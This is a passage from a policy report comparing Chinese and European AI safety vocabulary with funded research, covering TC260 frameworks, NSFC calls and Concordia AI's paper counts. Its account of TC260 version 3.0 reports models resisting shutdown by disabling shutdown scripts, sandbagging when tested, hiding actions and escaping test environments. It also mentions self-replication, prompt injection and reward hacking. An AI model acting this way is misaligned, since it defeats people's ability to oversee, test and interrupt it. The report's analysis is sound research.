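The last row matters most. *Shikong* means loss of control, so the Chinese phrase refers to AI that people can no longer control, but in English an "uncontrolled risk" could be any danger that nobody is managing, such as a data leak. Anyone who searched the English translation for "loss of control" would find the title of the principle but miss the sentence about human survival.

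*Kexin* can mean either "trusted" or "trustworthy". The difference is smaller but still relevant to research, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A government could promote trusted AI by funding labelling and public education, but it would have to fund testing if it wanted trustworthy AI.

If the translation used "secure" instead of "safe", the phrase would become "secure, reliable and controllable" technology, which sounds like a purchasing standard for computer networks. That reading is plausible because a cybersecurity committee wrote the passage. "Safe" is the better choice here because the passage refers to human survival, but the right choice is less clear in other passages.

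One of these concerns *anquan hulan* (安全护栏), which the English version translates as "safety guardrails". According to the definition that CISS reprints, these measures filter a model's inputs and outputs to stop data leaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and to block undesirable output. "Safety guardrails" suggests research on harmful content, while "security guardrails" would suggest defence against attackers. The definition covers both, so an analyst who relied on either English term would miss one of the two kinds of research it calls for.

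TC260's own translators switch between "safety" and "security" when translating *anquan*. The principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) begin with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and later call for "safe" AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a very similar passage in Chinese, with *anquan* in both places. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as an *anquan* risk inherent in AI. Calling this a safety risk would puzzle most English-speaking safety researchers, but in Chinese *anquan* naturally covers it along with data poisoning and deceptive models.

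An English translation can also make a claim sound more confident. In version 2.0, the scenario of AI escaping human control begins with *bu paichu* (不排除), "it cannot be ruled out that". The Straits Times used much the same wording for the scenario in version 1.0, but TC260's English text of that version uses the less hedged "there is a risk". The Chinese heading in version 2.0 also puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English omits. The drafters probably used them to avoid endorsing the idea that a machine could become conscious.

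### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 framework

In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development of AI. The plan was mainly about building an industry, and the phrase didn't specify who should control what.

The 2019 governance principles from the expert committee mentioned above were more specific. Under *anquan kekong*, the committee asked for AI systems that were more transparent, explainable, reliable, controllable and robust against interference. Research on interpretability, adversarial robustness, verification and oversight could all fit under that heading, which was nearly as broad as "trustworthy" is in European and American policy.

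In October 2023 Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a diplomatic text aimed largely at other countries. It asked developers to make sure that AI was "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The wording now identified humans as the ones in control, though it didn't specify which humans.

TC260 wrote version 1.0 of its framework to implement that initiative. The framework lists loss of control last among ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It describes a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. Its technical measures for ethical risks are filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in important sectors. These measures give laboratories little to work on for the problem of models that copy themselves.

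Version 2.0 had more practical guidance for engineers. Besides the new principle, it called on developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control, according to the CISS glossary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists kill switches and ways to roll a model back to an earlier version. It compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

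In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This is a fairly direct request for work on monitoring, oversight and correction.

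Xi repeated the 2023 phrase on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where The Straits Times quotes him calling for AI to "always remain under human control". *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) says he set out China's clearest vision yet for AI there. The phrase was almost three years old, but Xi had never attended the conference before, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. An analyst who dated the policy to July 2026 would wrongly treat the previous three years of papers as research that came before it.

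Xi also mentioned "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, which match two of TC260's three risk categories, so the terms may have come from the technical document. TC260 seems to have borrowed from Xi's speech too. In the preface to version 3.0, it promises to answer four "questions of the times" about AI. It probably took these from the speech, because *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, opens with four such questions and then turns directly to the speech.

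TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, gives *anquan kekong* as part of its guiding principle. The principle on loss of control keeps its version 2.0 title, but its text now focuses on agents whose behaviour gets out of control and no longer mentions value alignment.

The description of the risks changed most. Version 1.0 had a short scenario about the future, whereas version 3.0 lists things models have reportedly done. Some resisted shutdown and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. A few broke out of their test environments into real external systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens *caozuo kekongxing* (操作可控性, "operational controllability"), people's ability to interrupt a system, and the validity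 of safety tests. *Kekong* here clearly refers to control of a machine, and the work falls under oversight and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, so much of the vocabulary in version 3.0 probably came from researchers, as "nanotechnology" did in the United States. Ding noticed something similar in the report translated for ChinAI. Its authors, who came from government bodies and an industry alliance, cited Stanford's AI Index and German work on attacks against language models.

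Version 3.0 also uses "alignment" differently from how many English-speaking researchers would expect. In one passage, false or biased training data disturbs a model's *jiazhiguan duiqi* (价值观对齐, "value alignment"), so that it gives less accurate answers or even produces unlawful content. The passage belongs under content safety and fairness because the failure it describes is bad output, but it would have been counted as research on specifying goals in a search for "value alignment".

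The frameworks also have less legal force than English coverage sometimes implies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", though a standards committee issued it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains, in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

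### Whose control, and over what

A Chinese official who calls for controllable AI might be worried about AI systems that don't obey their operators, or about the public reading things the Communist Party doesn't want it to read. People who study Chinese policy disagree about which worry is the main one.

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that "control" in China's AI debate means the Party's control of information. In Lee's account, Americans debate safety versus speed and see the model as the source of danger, while Chinese officials debate control versus speed. The officials want AI used everywhere, with a target of more than 90% adoption of agents and similar products by 2030, but they fear that its spread will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order.

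Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. One of Chen's examples is a convincing fabrication about a senior leader that spreads quickly and sets off unrest. His remedies include stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) also picks out the threat to the political regime. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) treats China's AI race as inseparable from preserving the Party's control.

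The essay is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Chen's job is to protect the regime, and a minister writing about AI would presumably start with his own responsibilities. Chen was also worried about technical threats. The Straits Times reports that in the same essay he called advanced American models a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, has better evidence in standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update them monthly. The tests cover 31 "main safety and security risks", headed by violations of "core socialist values". A sample question bank that one of the drafting bodies helped to write treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Companies must meet the standards before they can legally launch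 a model, whereas TC260's framework has no such force.

The standards also affect what models tell people. Alex Colville of China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work instead. The third suggested some programmes but added government-sponsored ones.

The documents on the other side of the dispute are just as clear. The Straits Times traces the loss-of-control scenario from version 1.0 of the framework to Xi's speech. Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the CISS glossary entry, defines loss of control, without reference to censorship, as a situation in which a system doesn't pursue the objectives people intended or people can't effectively supervise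 and interrupt it. In this report's codes, the first part of that definition falls under specifying goals and the second under monitoring, oversight and correction.

Much of the disagreement comes from reading different kinds of text. The sharpest disagreement is over a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The Chinese title uses the single word *anquan*, where the English version has "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, saw in the pledge a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophic risks. Colville points out that 10 of the 17 signatories also helped draft the CAC's standards, and concludes that *anquan* probably meant mainly political security in the pledge too. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can help write a censorship standard it has to obey and still worry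 about catastrophic risks when it signs a voluntary pledge.

Version 2.0 of the framework uses control in both senses. It defines guardrails in terms of the *kekongxing* (controllability) of generated content, while its principle on loss of control is about keeping AI under human control. Lee grants that concern about loss of control is "not absent" from Chinese policy but thinks the people who hold it have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. Lee's view seems right for the rules companies must obey today, though the May 2026 guidelines suggest that those people are gaining power.

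Lee also asks whose control Xi means by "human control". That is a good political question, but it matters less for classifying research, because a mechanism that reliably shuts down an AI agent is the same piece of engineering whether a company, a user or a Party official operates it. The classification depends more on what is being controlled. Work on controlling a machine's behaviour belongs under oversight, and work on controlling what citizens can read belongs under content safety. Grant records are the place to check which kind Chinese agencies fund, because a rule for chatbot companies doesn't bind a science foundation.

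### Human control and super intelligence at the 2026 summit

Xi met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. In public remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control". Trump had written earlier that AI should stay "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

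*习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the talks, gives Xi's word as *guankong* (管控), which combines managing with controlling. Officials also use it for borders and public health measures. "Human control" is a fair translation, though it loses the administrative tone. *Kekong* ("controllable") appears once in the account, in a phrase about keeping disagreements between the two countries under control. Software that counted the word would wrongly record the summit as a statement on controllable AI.

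The American announcement used different terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by Lee, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the dialogue was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

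Li and Yan report that Xi proposed continuing an "AI dialogue" (人工智能对话), and they don't mention super intelligence. This omission doesn't prove that China rejected the American term, because their account dates from the day of the talks and the White House fact sheet dates from the end of the visit. The better comparison is between the fact sheet and the statement Beijing issued at the end of the visit.

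"Human control" also reveals more about the research than "super intelligence" does, because it points to work on oversight. "Super intelligence" describes only a system's capability, and researchers could study such a system's goals, its security or its effect on wages. A channel for "SI incidents" would exclude accidents involving ordinary AI if officials took the term literally.

The leaders met again in November, and the reports were hard to reconcile. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on 19 November. A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up common rules, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state agency. Sputnik's report, in Chinese, called them *anquan* rules. Trump was speaking English, and *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translating the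 report back into English can't show which word he used.

### Common reading errors

Most of these mistakes leave traces that someone with a dictionary and the original text can find, even without fluent Chinese.

| Error | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Taking *zizhu kekong* for control of a machine | The neighbouring sentences are about chips, basic software or foreign suppliers | Search for 自主可控 and remove those hits before counting 可控 |
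| Treating "safety" and "security" as two Chinese ideas | The English alternates where the Chinese repeats 安全 | Which failure the passage wants to prevent |
| Counting *kekong* without the noun it describes | The hits include diplomatic disagreements and bank computers | The noun attached to each hit |
| Treating official English as exact | An odd phrase appears, such as "uncontrolled risks" | The Chinese for that phrase |
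| Reading "value alignment" as research on goals | The examples are biased or unlawful outputs | The problem code of the examples |
| Treating guidance as law | The issuer is a committee and the text has no penalties | Who issued it, and whether companies must comply |
| Dating a phrase from its most famous use | The same characters appear in an older text | The earliest official text that contains them |
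| Using one government's account of a meeting for both sides | The other side's account has different key terms | Both accounts, from the same day if possible |
| Translating a translation back | The speaker was not speaking the language of the report | A transcript in the speaker's own language |

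## Following Chinese policy words into grants and papers

Chinese policy words reach laboratories through funding guides (指南, *zhinan*), which list the research directions a funder will pay for. Scientists apply under one of those directions, the funder chooses which proposals to support, and papers follow a year or more later. At each step, people can keep the word but apply it to a different research problem.

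The two most relevant funders are the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which pays for basic research, and a national major project on new-generation AI, which began under the science ministry and pays for larger and more applied work. In January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* cited Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. By then the State Council had been asking for controllable AI for more than six years.

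### What the funders asked for

That same month, the NSFC took applications for a small programme on generative AI. According to the guide, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, it would fund six one-year projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each. Only one of the six directions was mainly about safety, and its title included value and safety alignment for large models. But the NSFC's stated concern was unsafe generated content, and it wanted alignment methods that made models less harmful and more resistant to attack. Since the main code depends on the failure that the research is meant to prevent, this direction belongs under content safety and fairness first, and specifying goals and values second.

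*Kekong* ("controllable") appears in a larger NSFC call on data science and AI from November 2024, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024). One of the call's aims was a "reliable and controllable" framework for AI governance and safety. Three of the twelve directions served that aim, and each had a different policy word in its title.

| Direction | Problems the NSFC listed | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
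| Trustworthy (可信) evaluation of human-machine interaction | Attacks on AI agents, privacy risks, weaknesses when several agents cooperate | Adversarial robustness | Security of AI systems |
| Intrinsic safety and controllability (安全可控) of models | Incomplete verification, weak robustness, copied models, abnormal behaviour | Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Security of AI systems |
| Identifying generated content and aligning (对齐) values | Undetected AI-made content, harmful output, unfair output | Content safety and fairness | Specifying goals and values |

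The "controllable" direction contains seven research tasks. Three concern copyright: a theory of copyright protection for large models, watermarks and fingerprints that identify a model, and a way to verify ownership from outside. Two are about why models are vulnerable and how to reverse-engineer their neurons. The last two, on finding and correcting abnormal behaviour, are closest to what most readers would expect from the title. None of the tasks involves shutting a model down or handing a decision back to a person.

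Applicants did not have to cover everything in a direction, so a team could have applied for the "controllable" funding with a watermarking project. Removing *kekong* ("controllable") from the title would not change any of the seven tasks. A coder who saw the title first would probably have chosen monitoring, oversight and correction as the main code.

The NSFC set aside 35 million yuan (about $5 million) for 10 to 15 two-year projects across twelve directions. If it divided the money evenly among the directions, the three safety directions would get 8.75 million yuan in total and the "controllable" one about 2.9 million, enough for a single project. On the same assumption, the January call would have given its one safety direction 500,000 yuan. Funding for safety therefore probably grew a lot in 2024, from a very low base, but the increase was spread across several problems described in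 different terms.

Applicants in all twelve directions had to show how they would test their work on Chinese hardware and software. The idea of *zizhu kekong* (control of China's own technology supply) probably affected more projects than the idea of controlling a machine did, though the guide doesn't use the phrase.

### Explainable AI and trustworthy science

A major NSFC research programme has had "explainable" in its name since at least 2022. The latest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), cites deep learning's weak robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as the reasons for the programme. From these reasons alone, one would expect a good deal of safety research.

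The eleven directions for 2026 include designing stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), aircraft engines and proteins that survive extreme industrial conditions. None is mainly about safety, though two come fairly close. One is about why networks sometimes memorise and sometimes reason. This is close to interpretability, but the purpose is to train models better and design new architectures. The other, on models that simulate the physical world, includes planning under risk and coping with rare events. The NSFC planned about five projects at 2 million yuan each and four at 3 to 5 million each, so the programme's 2026 round was worth 22 to 30 million yuan, not much less than the whole November 2024 call.

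The word "explainable" is justified here, because a network with the laws of physics built into it is easier to explain than one without them. Scientists have good reasons to want such a network, but they are solving a different problem from the researcher who wants to know why a chatbot lied. *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers a similar range of topics for 2025, from brain-inspired models to materials science. The stated aims in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* are the same as those for 2026.

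The national major project uses another word, "trustworthy". In mid-2026 the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence issued a project guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. One of its six tasks falls under the heading "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信). The guide never uses *kekong*, although TC260 had made that term part of a principle on loss of control nine months earlier. The project's 2022 draft guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议（征求意见稿）*, had already listed "safe and trustworthy" among the bottlenecks that researchers should overcome.

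The 2026 task is to stop AI systems from making things up when they do science. Teams must build tools that detect false citations at least 90% of the time, trace where data came from with at least 85% accuracy, and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%. The tools should also catch experiments that can't be carried out and conclusions that violate scientific laws. Of the eight problem codes, "unfamiliar conditions and verification" fits best, though not perfectly. "Adversarial robustness" is second because the guide also covers poisoned tools and contaminated data. The office calls part of the work "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), meaning that a model's reasoning should agree with how nature works.

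| Call | Safety words in the guide | Directions mainly about safety | Planned money for the whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, generative AI, January 2024 | Trustworthy, aligned | 1 of 6 | 3 million yuan |
| NSFC, data science and AI, November 2024 | Reliable, controllable, trustworthy, aligned | 3 of 12 | 35 million yuan |
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2026 | Explainable | 0 of 11 | 22–30 million yuan |
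| National major project, first batch of 2026 | Trustworthy | 1 of 6 (3 of up to 43 projects) | State share not given |

In November 2023 a group of Chinese academics, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed an international statement calling for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. None of these four funding calls devotes a third of its research directions to safety, even though counting directions is a generous measure of safety's share.

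Keyword searches of the guides can also return false matches. In *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, *kekong* describes a loss of accuracy that stays below 1% when engineers add privacy protection. In the November 2024 call, it describes a way of generating video and sound that users can edit precisely. The 2026 explainable AI guide uses *duiqi* ("alignment") in a passage on matching images of diseased tissue to written diagnoses.

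Provinces and cities issue their own calls for proposals, in which the safety words have even less to do with the work. In its *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, Jiangsu asks for industry models that are "safe and trustworthy, compliant and controllable". The targets include a 20% gain in accuracy over general models, capacity for a thousand simultaneous requests and a response within 50 milliseconds. A model could meet all three without being controllable. The same guide uses *zizhu kekong* to describe the province's innovation system. Hunan's *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南* mentions the "endogenous safety" of large models once, between machine learning and multi-agent systems in a list of algorithms.

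### From guides to awards

Only the awards show which of the topics requested in a guide were funded. The NSFC's November 2024 call had 10 to 15 projects for twelve directions, so it may have funded two teams to work on controllability, or none. The guide gives the total budget but doesn't divide it by direction.

The national major project is harder to follow. Its guide doesn't state how much the state will pay, but it requires at least four yuan of matching money for every yuan from the state, which limits the state's share to a fifth. Researchers also don't always get the guide from a public website. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) tells staff to log in to the application system or ask the university's research office for the full text. A sample of only openly posted guides will be biased, because it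 depends on which universities happened to upload them.

To complete the chain for any of these calls, an analyst needs each winner's project title, institution, abstract and budget. An analyst can also work backwards from papers. Chinese scientists usually list their NSFC grant numbers at the end of a paper, so an analyst can collect safety papers, look up the grants and compare each paper's problem code with its grant's.

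The directed calls are too small to explain most of the papers, whichever projects they funded. If the NSFC spread its awards evenly across directions, its two 2024 calls paid for four or five safety projects. Concordia AI counted about 18 safety papers a month from Chinese institutions that year, before the larger call's projects had begun. Most of the support must have come from other sources, such as company budgets, university salaries and ordinary NSFC grants, for which scientists propose their own subjects.

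### What Chinese groups publish

Concordia AI keeps the best-known count of Chinese safety papers. As described in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the count includes papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The papers must study what Concordia calls frontier AI, which mostly means large general-purpose models, plus AI models for scientific research. The count excludes military AI, most of AI security (including the protection of model weights), and many safety papers on smaller models.

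Concordia identifies research groups through "anchor authors", the last two or three people listed on a paper, who usually guided the work. It counts a group as key if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers.

The count rose from an average of 6 papers a month between roughly April and October 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the next half year. Across 2024 the average was 18, and Concordia AI thought at the time that interest might have levelled off. The count later rose to around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to Concordia's July 2026 report, which EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites. The number of key groups grew from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December and 28 in 2026, when 20 of them were at universities.

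The timing of the first jump doesn't show that Xi's October 2023 call for AI "always under human control" caused it. The jump began just after the call, but papers that appeared that November came from work that began months earlier, when researchers everywhere were reacting to ChatGPT. The later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they are totals for single months, which rise and fall with conference deadlines, while the earlier ones are averages. The later figures also don't show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole.

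"Chinese" is also a loose category. Concordia's 2024 list of key groups included Microsoft Research Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were in the United States. Neither depends much on Chinese state grants, so they are a useful comparison group. If the mix of problems they study changes in the same way as it does at university laboratories, the NSFC's wording is probably not the cause.

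Concordia sorts the papers into categories it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. These categories match the eight problem codes only roughly.

| Concordia's category | Examples from its 2024 report | Nearest problem codes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training on human feedback; making models unlearn material; agents that follow social norms | Specifying goals and values; content safety and fairness |
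| Robustness | Jailbreaks; misleading images; hidden backdoors in agents | Adversarial robustness |
| Systemic safety | Misuse in chemistry; watermarks; deepfake detection | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities; content safety and fairness |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Tests for power-seeking and for help with biological or chemical harm | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities |
| Monitoring (interpretability) | Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity | Interpretability |
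| Monitoring (other) | Detecting trojans; checking whether a model's confidence is justified | Adversarial robustness; unfamiliar conditions and verification |

Concordia has no separate category for "monitoring, oversight and correction", the code closest to the policy meaning of controllability. It filed some early work on overseeing stronger models under alignment, which it defines partly as "controlling propensities of AI systems". Even a large increase in research on interrupting agents would therefore be hard to see in its topic shares. Concordia also might not count a team that used the NSFC's "controllable" funding to work on model copyright.

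Alignment was the largest category in spring 2024, and interpretability was much smaller than the other main directions. By the end of that year, alignment and robustness still led, but interpretability had grown in number and share. Seventeen papers in 2024 had "agent" in the title. Concordia's newsletters have since featured work on self-replicating agents and safer protein models and, in 2026, work on agent security and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour). These are editors' selections, so they show which topics exist but not how common each is.

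### The Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, helped write roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 report. Its early safety work was mostly testing. SALAD-Bench, one of its benchmarks, has more than 200 questions on categories including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. A third project rewrote requests as code to test whether a model's safety training still worked.

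The lab also influences what others study. In April 2025, it and the city government jointly called for research on large models in the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The first three directions were robots that teach themselves, models that keep evolving on their own, and stronger scientific reasoning, with 500,000 yuan for each project in the first two. All three are about capability, and the second might alarm a regulator worried about loss of control.

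The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, has argued for advancing capability and safety together. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 he became chair of a standards group with vice-chairs from a police research institute and the national cyber emergency centre. At its first meeting he urged members to anticipate frontier risks. Since he helps to set standards, the lab's research may have shaped official language. A match between that language and the lab's papers is therefore weak evidence that the language shaped the research.

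### Controllability or the international literature

Most of this research would look familiar to readers of English-language papers. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese partner tried to improve Constitutional AI, the American company Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. A Tsinghua team and the company RealAI attacked Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with altered images. Tianjin University tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", two long-standing concerns of Western safety researchers. Chinese readers also follow Western safety debates closely. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that a popular WeChat account summarised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive within a day.

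The resemblance partly results from how Concordia counts. Its database uses American categories and focuses on large models, so it will mostly contain work that fits the international literature. It wouldn't include reliability engineering for a power grid or research on secure Chinese chips.

Interpretability is a better test because the word entered Chinese funding before the research grew. The NSFC was paying for "explainable" AI by 2022, yet in spring 2024 Concordia still found little work on explaining frontier models. That work grew later in 2024, with methods similar to the mechanistic interpretability that Western laboratories had made popular. This suggests that Chinese researchers were influenced more by new methods than by the NSFC's wording. However, much Chinese interpretability research uses smaller models, which Concordia excludes, so the NSFC may have had an effect that Concordia's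 database can't show.

The origin of Chinese research on self-replication is less clear. According to Concordia AI, TC260 mentioned self-replication as a long-term risk in a February 2024 technical document. A month later, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and named autonomous replication as one of five red lines for AI, and Chinese researchers have since published ways to measure the risk. The document and the meeting were too close together for the dates to show whether the researchers took the problem from policy or from colleagues abroad. Research on agents, however, came before the government's May 2026 guidelines for them.

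Official concern about loss of control may be too weak to steer much research. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

On balance, the mix of research topics follows the international literature much more closely than it follows the policy word "controllable". The effect of Chinese policy is easier to see in what researchers test for. FLAMES scores models on harmony because Chinese developers have to care about official values, and the NSFC's 2024 alignment directions were largely about acceptable output.

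### Who pays for safety work

Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong who works on interpretability, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't find enough funding, especially from industry. He said many researchers were self-motivated and did safety work in their own time, which didn't necessarily help their careers. This is one person's account from before the NSFC's 2024 calls, but it suggests why academics would choose safety topics that also count as mainstream machine learning. A leading conference is probably open to a paper on jailbreaks but not to a shutdown procedure for a government agency.

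Private donors do little to fill the gap. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes summarises, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. Chinese law requires foreign charities to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through that partner's bank account. Corvino thinks these rules and the funding structure push researchers towards established institutions.

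An American scientist whose subject falls out of favour may be able to seek funding from a foundation, but a Chinese scientist has fewer alternatives to the state and the big companies. Chinese researchers therefore have more reason to adopt official vocabulary and to avoid subjects that officials dislike. Papers on controllable AI from a university in Beijing could reflect either pressure, which matters when testing the effect of policy words.

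No published figure shows how much Chinese donors give to AI safety. *Giving China 2024*, a survey by Tsinghua University and Yishan Data, puts donations to all scientific research at 14.6 billion yuan in 2023. A quarter of one percent of that would pay for the NSFC's entire November 2024 call, so safety researchers could have received a substantial sum or almost nothing without noticeably changing the total.

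The government's content tests for public chatbots give companies a more direct incentive. Regulators get access to the model before launch, and both the provincial and national offices must approve it. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered. The tests create steady demand for question banks, filters and ways of training models to refuse, all of which belong under content safety and fairness. Even the state-backed AI Industry Alliance's safety benchmark was mostly about content and data, with a few questions on topics such as hostility to humanity.

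Some company research is unrelated to these rules. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 covered how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which an agent learns to score well without doing the task. This work falls under specifying goals and values, and a company has a commercial reason to do it because customers won't pay for an agent that only appears to do the task.

Chinese AI companies publish little of their safety work. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 models, nine of them at or before launch. The companies must have run many more tests to register their chatbots, so a count of papers probably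 understates how much Chinese safety work is about content.

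## Following "trustworthy AI" from European guidelines to funded projects

European AI grants are easier to follow than Chinese ones because the European Commission publishes its calls, the winners and summaries of their results. The policy term "trustworthy AI" also has a clear starting point. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people advising the Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

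### Seven requirements and their critics

The High-Level Expert Group on AI chose the word "trustworthy" before it consulted the public, since the word appears in the title of the first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The group then received more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and kept the term in the final title. The final text defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and breaks this down into seven requirements. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the guidelines end with an assessment list for companies that build or use AI.

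| Requirement | Nearest problem code |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Monitoring, oversight and correction |
| Technical robustness and safety | Unfamiliar conditions and verification; adversarial robustness |
| Privacy and data governance | Security of AI systems, in part |
| Transparency | Interpretability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Content safety and fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
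| Accountability | None |

None of the seven requirements corresponds to specifying goals and values or to evaluating dangerous capabilities. The list does cover AI's electricity use, and the Commission later funded research on it, though most safety researchers wouldn't count it as a safety problem.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, criticised the guidelines as soon as they came out. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. That objection fails if trust means accepted dependence, as it did for Avizienis and colleagues. But that definition doesn't resolve his other complaint, that trustworthy AI was a marketing story.

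The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines. Häggström (2019) agreed with him that industry cultivates debates about ethics to buy time and distract the public. Both men had lost an argument over the text, so neither was a neutral observer. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

Two years later, Metzinger explained the commercial reasoning in an interview with *Forschung & Lehre* (2021), a German magazine for academics. He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, though nobody wanted to admit it. If people couldn't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, ethically trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point. By then he was defending the basic idea as exactly right. Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022)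 raise the same suspicion in the subtitle of *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, where they ask whether the label is a mark of distinction or a sales trick.

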